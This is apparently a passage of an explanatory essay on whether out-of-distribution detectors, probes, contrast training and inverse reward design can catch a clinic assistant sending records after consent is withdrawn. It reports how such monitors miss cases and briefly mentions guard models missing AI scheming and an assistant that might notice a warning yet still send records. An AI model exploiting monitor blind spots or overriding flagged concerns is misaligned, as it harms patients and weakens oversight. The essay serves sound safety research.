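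For the clinic, a larger language model would probably represent the clause in Variant B more clearly, and the developers wouldn't need to foresee anything for this to happen. But a distance score would still dilute the clause's effect, because it also reflects everything else that varies between requests.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Its members should agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement can serve as a novelty score:

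uncertainty of the average answer = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement

Suppose two classifiers choose between "send" and "refuse". If both give each answer a probability of 50%, their average prediction has 1 bit of uncertainty, and none of it comes from disagreement. If one gives "send" 90% and the other gives it 10%, the average and its uncertainty are the same, but 0.53 bits now come from disagreement.

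Li and colleagues object that disagreement between ensemble members shrinks as the training data grow, even though new inputs remain just as possible. With unlimited ordinary data, every member would give the same answers, so disagreement could not reveal new inputs. They illustrate this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a statistical approximation that represents many possible final layers at once. As the number of training images increased, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single model.

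An ensemble may still help when examples are scarce, since unlimited data is an extreme case. But the clinic's validation data could contain a million requests without one in which consent had been withdrawn, and nothing in those requests would lead classifiers trained on them to disagree about Variant B. Feng and colleagues' five guard models also nearly always agreed, even on misconduct they missed.

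### Example outliers and an "unseen" class

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of foreign examples. The training objective has two parts:

loss = error on ordinary examples + *α* · departure from equal probabilities on outliers

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way, using photographs from Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. Detection improved on most collections of new objects, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs. The network also got worse at its main task, and its accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%.

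That drawback matters for Variant A, the harmless request in an unfamiliar language. If the clinic trained its classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of strange texts, the classifier might handle Variant A worse. If none of those texts involved consent, the training would probably do little for Variant B.

Developers can also add a class for anything that doesn't belong to the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the added class. The network put bottles and cans in the added class, since they resemble cups, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

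In the clinic, the 50 requests from strangers would serve the same purpose as the cups. A classifier trained to put them in an "other" class might recognise a request from another kind of impostor, but Variant B comes from the usual relative and resembles the requests in the "send" class. A class for withdrawn consent would be more useful, but the developers could add it only after identifying the missing fact themselves.

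### Better density models

Improving a model of the training data can make detection worse. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. Ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs is also centred on 0, and flagging the numbers to which it gives a low density yields an AUROC of about 85%. A badly wrong model centred on −10 yields about 92%, because it gives larger numbers lower densities and the new inputs tend to be larger.

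Deliberately choosing the wrong model requires knowing on which side the new inputs lie. The same conflict appears with real images. Li and colleagues took the bell curves that Mahalanobis distance fits to a network's features and gradually replaced their measured spread with an equal spread in every direction. As they did so, the curves fitted ordinary images less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. The Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, failed badly at detecting textures. It could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy versions, although it was not trained on textures.

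A perfect density model has a further problem, because density depends on how someone chooses to describe the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the standard formula for changing a description *x* into another description *z*:

*p(z)* = *p(x)* / |*dz*/*dx*|

Where the new description spreads cases apart, their density falls, and where it squeezes them together, their density rises. Take a warehouse of cube-shaped boxes whose sides measure between 0 and 1 metre, with a density of 2*x* at side length *x*. Staff could record each box by its side, the area of one face or its volume. These records contain the same information, since each can be calculated from the others, but they give different densities:

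| Box | Density by side | Density by face area | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of 0.1 metres | 0.2 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Side of 0.9 metres | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

A detector that flags low densities would pick out the small box if staff recorded side lengths and the large one if they recorded volumes. If they recorded face areas, it couldn't rank the boxes. Each density is exactly right, so more data or a better model wouldn't settle which box is unusual.

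Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of description can give every input almost any density, even if the description contains only relevant information. They also construct an image of mostly black pixels with a few white ones, which a person would see as the obvious anomalies. The white pixels share a tiny range of colour values while the black ones are spread over a larger range, so the densities are equal, and a density-based detector flags only one shade of dark grey.

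These are constructed cases, and engineers rarely choose a description that misleads their own detector. The proof shows that density isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that density will fail on any particular task. It also covers continuous quantities, whereas text is a series of separate tokens. However, Le Lan and Dinh argue that text involves a similar choice, because probabilities depend on how one divides up the words and which differences one counts.

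In the clinic, almost any exact wording is very improbable, whether the request is routine or not. If the developers instead sorted requests by whether consent still stood, every validated request would fall into one group and Variant B would fall into another that had been empty. This would make Variant B stand out, but only someone who already knew that consent mattered would sort requests this way.

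One remedy is to divide the density of ordinary inputs by a second density that describes the expected anomalies. Changing how inputs are described affects both densities equally, so the ratio stays the same. This remedy requires an explicit guess about what the anomalies will look like. For Variant B, that means a model of requests made after consent has ended.

### When can a detector be learned at all?

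A second formal limit concerns what a detector can learn from training examples. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls detection learnable if some procedure, given enough ordinary examples, gets as close as one likes to the best available rule for every combination of ordinary and new inputs under consideration. The paper proves that no procedure can do this if the ordinary and new inputs overlap in some of those combinations.

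Suppose ordinary inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally common, and half of the inputs after release are new. In one case, the new inputs are the numbers from 11 to 20, so the best rule accepts only 1 to 10 and makes no mistakes. In another, the new inputs are all 9 or 10, so the best rule flags 9 and 10 and is wrong 10% of the time, while accepting them would be wrong 50% of the time. The training examples are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them cannot show which rule to use.

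Keeping ordinary and new inputs separate doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a detector has received the ordinary values 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, an input of 1.2 could be an ordinary value that hasn't come up yet, or it could be new. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detectors can't overcome this in general, even under a weaker definition of learning that sets no fixed limit on the number of examples.

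Garov and Chaudhuri also show that a gap between new and ordinary inputs would help. If every new input lies more than 0.2 from every ordinary one, the detector can safely accept 1.2, because it is only 0.1 from a known example. With enough examples, almost every ordinary input will be within 0.2 of a known one. Detection can also be learned if ordinary and new inputs don't overlap and the density of either group changes smoothly enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work as well as they do because real data have such properties.

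Fang and colleagues likewise find that detection is learnable for images whose labels and styles clearly differ from the familiar ones, and they conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere. Their theory is less encouraging for Variant B. Its text differs from that of a routine request, but its features may overlap with those of routine requests if the clause barely changes them. Even if they don't overlap, the gap is probably small, because two routine requests with different greetings and dates may differ more from each other than either does from Variant B. A detector that accepted only requests very close to a validated one would need an enormous number of validated requests to avoid constant false alarms.

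### A probe for withdrawn consent

A probe is a small classifier that detects one fact from a model's internal numbers. Unlike a density score, it learns from labelled cases, and those labels stay the same when the description of the cases changes. The clinic's developers could write several hundred routine requests, add a withdrawal of consent to a copy of each, and record the assistant's features for both versions. They would then fit a linear boundary between the two groups and set the alarm threshold using other routine requests.

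The closest measured equivalents are the oracle that Li and colleagues trained and Balachandran's classifier for the Macintosh posts. Both beat ordinary detectors, but neither involved a moral fact, so they support the method without showing how well it would work on consent.

If every training example of withdrawn consent used the word "withdrawn", a probe might respond to that word alone. It would then flag a note that the patient has not withdrawn consent and miss "please stop sharing my file with my brother". The developers should therefore test the probe on wordings left out of its training and on harmless clauses with similar vocabulary. They also need a model whose features retain the fact that consent was withdrawn.

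The probe for withdrawn consent would still miss a signature obtained by force. Nothing in its training would connect the two, except perhaps a general representation in the language model of the patient not wanting the records sent.

### Contrast cases in training

The developers could instead add such pairs to the training data for the classifier or the assistant itself, labelling the routine version "send" and the other "do not send". Because the two versions are otherwise identical, the model can't get both right by relying on who sent the request or which records it concerns. Consent now predicts the answer, which it didn't when the only refusals were for strangers, so training rewards the model for representing consent.

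Training on other kinds of misconduct helped the guard from Feng and colleagues handle cases of missing tools and scheming, but it barely helped with insecure code. Similarly, contrast cases about withdrawn consent might help the clinic with expired consent but not with a forged signature.

This repair works by making Variant B familiar. If the developers also add the new cases to the OOD detector's sample of familiar requests, later withdrawals will get lower novelty scores than before, and the detector will be less likely to flag them. This is a problem only if the assistant still doesn't refuse them reliably. To avoid it, the developers should fit the detector only to requests that the assistant may approve.

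### Asking which facts would change the verdict

A language model might supply facts that the developers overlooked. Before the assistant handles a request, the clinic could ask a model which facts would make it wrong to send the records. The list might include withdrawn consent, a false identity and a court order. The model would then check the request against each item and pass any match to staff.

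For Variant B, asking the model to list exceptions takes less foresight than a probe, because the developers only have to describe the decision. The model must have learned the relevant norms and be able to find the clause among other details. It seems safer to ask for the list before the decision, because a model that has already approved the request might list only facts that support its answer.

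This proposal is based on what language models can do, and its value for catching cases like Variant B is a conjecture. The language model that Feng and colleagues used to rate conversations against written principles missed most misconduct, which is a reason not to expect too much. Pattison's results also suggest that an assistant might notice a match on the list and still send the records, so the assistant shouldn't be free to overrule a match. If the list includes every conceivable objection, staff will have to review many harmless requests, but a list of only common objections may omit the fact that matters.

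### Treating untested features as uncertain

Inverse reward design assumes that designers' instructions are only evidence of what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Inverse Reward Design* for robots that follow a reward function, a formula that scores each possible course of action. Designers choose the formula with certain situations in mind, so its scores may be misleading in others.

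In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and her formula leaves out lava because she never thought of it. A robot that followed the formula literally would drive through lava if that were the shortest route.

The method asks which true goals could have led the designer to choose her formula. It assumes that

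*P*(chosen formula | true goal) ∝ exp(*β* · Σᵢ *wᵢφᵢ*)

where *wᵢ* is the true value of feature *i*, *φᵢ* is how much of that feature the robot encounters on average when it follows the formula on the designer's own maps, and *β* reflects how good the designer is at choosing formulas. There was no lava on those maps, so *φ* is 0 for lava and its true value drops out of the sum. The designer would have been equally likely to choose this formula whether lava was harmless or disastrous. The robot should therefore remain uncertain about lava while trusting what the formula implies about grass.

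Uncertainty alone doesn't change the robot's route. Suppose each step costs 1 point, and the robot can take three steps across one patch of lava or six steps around it. If the lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 points with equal probability, the short route scores −3 on average and beats the long route's −6. But the short route's worst possible score is −13. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case score, which in this example is the long one.

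In simulations, a robot using this approach reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for lava. It did nearly as well when it received only raw terrain measurements and the designer's formula was a simple function of them. It did noticeably worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target, sometimes labelling lava as the target.

The method fits Variant B well. The validated requests are equally compatible with the goal "send records to relatives who ask" and the goal "send records to relatives who ask while consent stands". An assistant that gave weight to both goals and considered the worst case would withhold the records. The developers would not have to anticipate withdrawals, but the assistant would need a record of the validated cases and a way to represent goals that depend on consent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be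 expected to work well unless the candidate goals include one close to the true goal.

It would also hold back Variant A, because the language of the request never varied in validation either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their robot, which would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. If 30 features were constant in the validated requests and each one differs in 1% of new requests, independently of the others, about 26% of new requests would have an untested value for at least one of them.

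They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be important. The assistant could ask whether a withdrawal of consent matters and whether an unfamiliar language does. A clerk could answer both at once, and each answer would apply to later requests. These questions are more useful than a novelty score because they show the clerk which difference to consider.

### Does better moral generalisation make detection unnecessary?

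An assistant that reads the withdrawal and refuses to send the records doesn't need an alarm. On this view, developers should focus on teaching systems to act well in new situations. Li and colleagues similarly argue that people often want a model to cope with changes in appearance, such as a noisy image or a different hospital's scanner, and that training it to be unsure about such inputs can undermine that aim. The clinic likewise wants its assistant to simply handle Variant A.

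An and Du (2026) report in *MoralReason* that a language model can be trained to apply a moral approach to unseen situations. They used 680 dilemmas from the existing MoralChoice collection on which human annotators had disagreed. They used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 to label which of two actions each of three moral theories would favour. Utilitarianism looks to the best outcome, deontology to duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethics to good character. They then trained a separate version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each theory, rewarding it for choosing the favoured action and for using the theory's vocabulary.

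A softmax function converts the models' choices into a relative preference among the three theories, so each theory's score lies between 0 and 1 and the three scores add up to 1. The scores therefore don't measure the share of dilemmas the model answered correctly. Training for utilitarianism raised its score from 0.207 to 0.964, and training for deontology raised its score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics did not raise its score above the starting 0.586.

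An and Du call their test out-of-distribution, but the test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training ones. They kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three theories did not all favour the same action, trained the model on the first 119 and tested it on the last 50. The model had not trained on those 50, so the result is evidence against simple memorisation. But the split did not hold out any particular kind of moral reason, so the test dilemmas are closer to new in-distribution cases in the sense used for detectors.

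Each reported score is also the model's best on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined. Choosing the best point with the test set tends to overstate how well a model will do on other cases.

Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the choice is whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Killing him is labeled utilitarian, and refusing gets the other two labels. If many of the dilemmas follow this pattern, a model could raise its utilitarian score by learning to prefer the more drastic action.

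A stricter test would be to leave every case of withdrawn consent out of training, then check whether the model refuses those requests while still approving similar ones with a harmless extra clause. Success would be good evidence for relying on generalisation, at least for consent. It would not show that the model handles facts nobody thought to test, which are what the clinic wanted its detector to catch.

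Some proposals for better moral judgment also depend on recognising novelty. *Accounting for Context* argues that a system should give less weight to rule-based theories in situations that the rules did not anticipate. Its example is a rescue robot with a rule against letting anyone injure a human being. If the robot finds a bystander cutting open a victim's throat to help him breathe, it should not intervene. The robot can reduce its trust in the rule only if it has some signal that the situation is unusual. In Variant B, a standard detector might not provide that signal.

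### The cost of naming more features

A targeted check catches only the difference it was built for, while a general detector covers many differences but is less sensitive to each. Extending the earlier clinic calculation shows how large this tradeoff is. Suppose again that there are 100 independent features, one of which shifts by 3 standard deviations when consent is withdrawn. Suppose also that each probe reads one of these features perfectly, and that the clinic accepts a 1% false positive rate for all its checks combined. The last column covers a different moral fact, which causes an equally large shift in a feature that no probe reads.

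| Check | Withdrawals of consent flagged | Cases with the unnamed fact flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One probe, for consent | 66% | 1% |
| 10 probes, including one for consent | 39% | 1% |
| 50 probes, including one for consent | 24% | 1% |
| Distance over all 100 features | 5% | 5% |

Each additional probe adds false alarms, so every threshold must be stricter to keep the total at 1%. Even with 50 probes, the clinic would catch far more withdrawals than with the distance score. For the unnamed fact, the distance score does better than the probes but still misses 95% of cases.

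The clinic could run both, as Feng and colleagues did when they combined a guard model with a detector, but the two would have to share one allowance of false alarms. It would make sense to give most of it to facts that could lead to serious harm if the assistant overlooked them. A language model's list of decisive facts, or the questions raised by inverse reward design, could suggest which facts to add. Someone at the clinic would still have to decide which of those facts justify more false alarms or a weaker check for consent.
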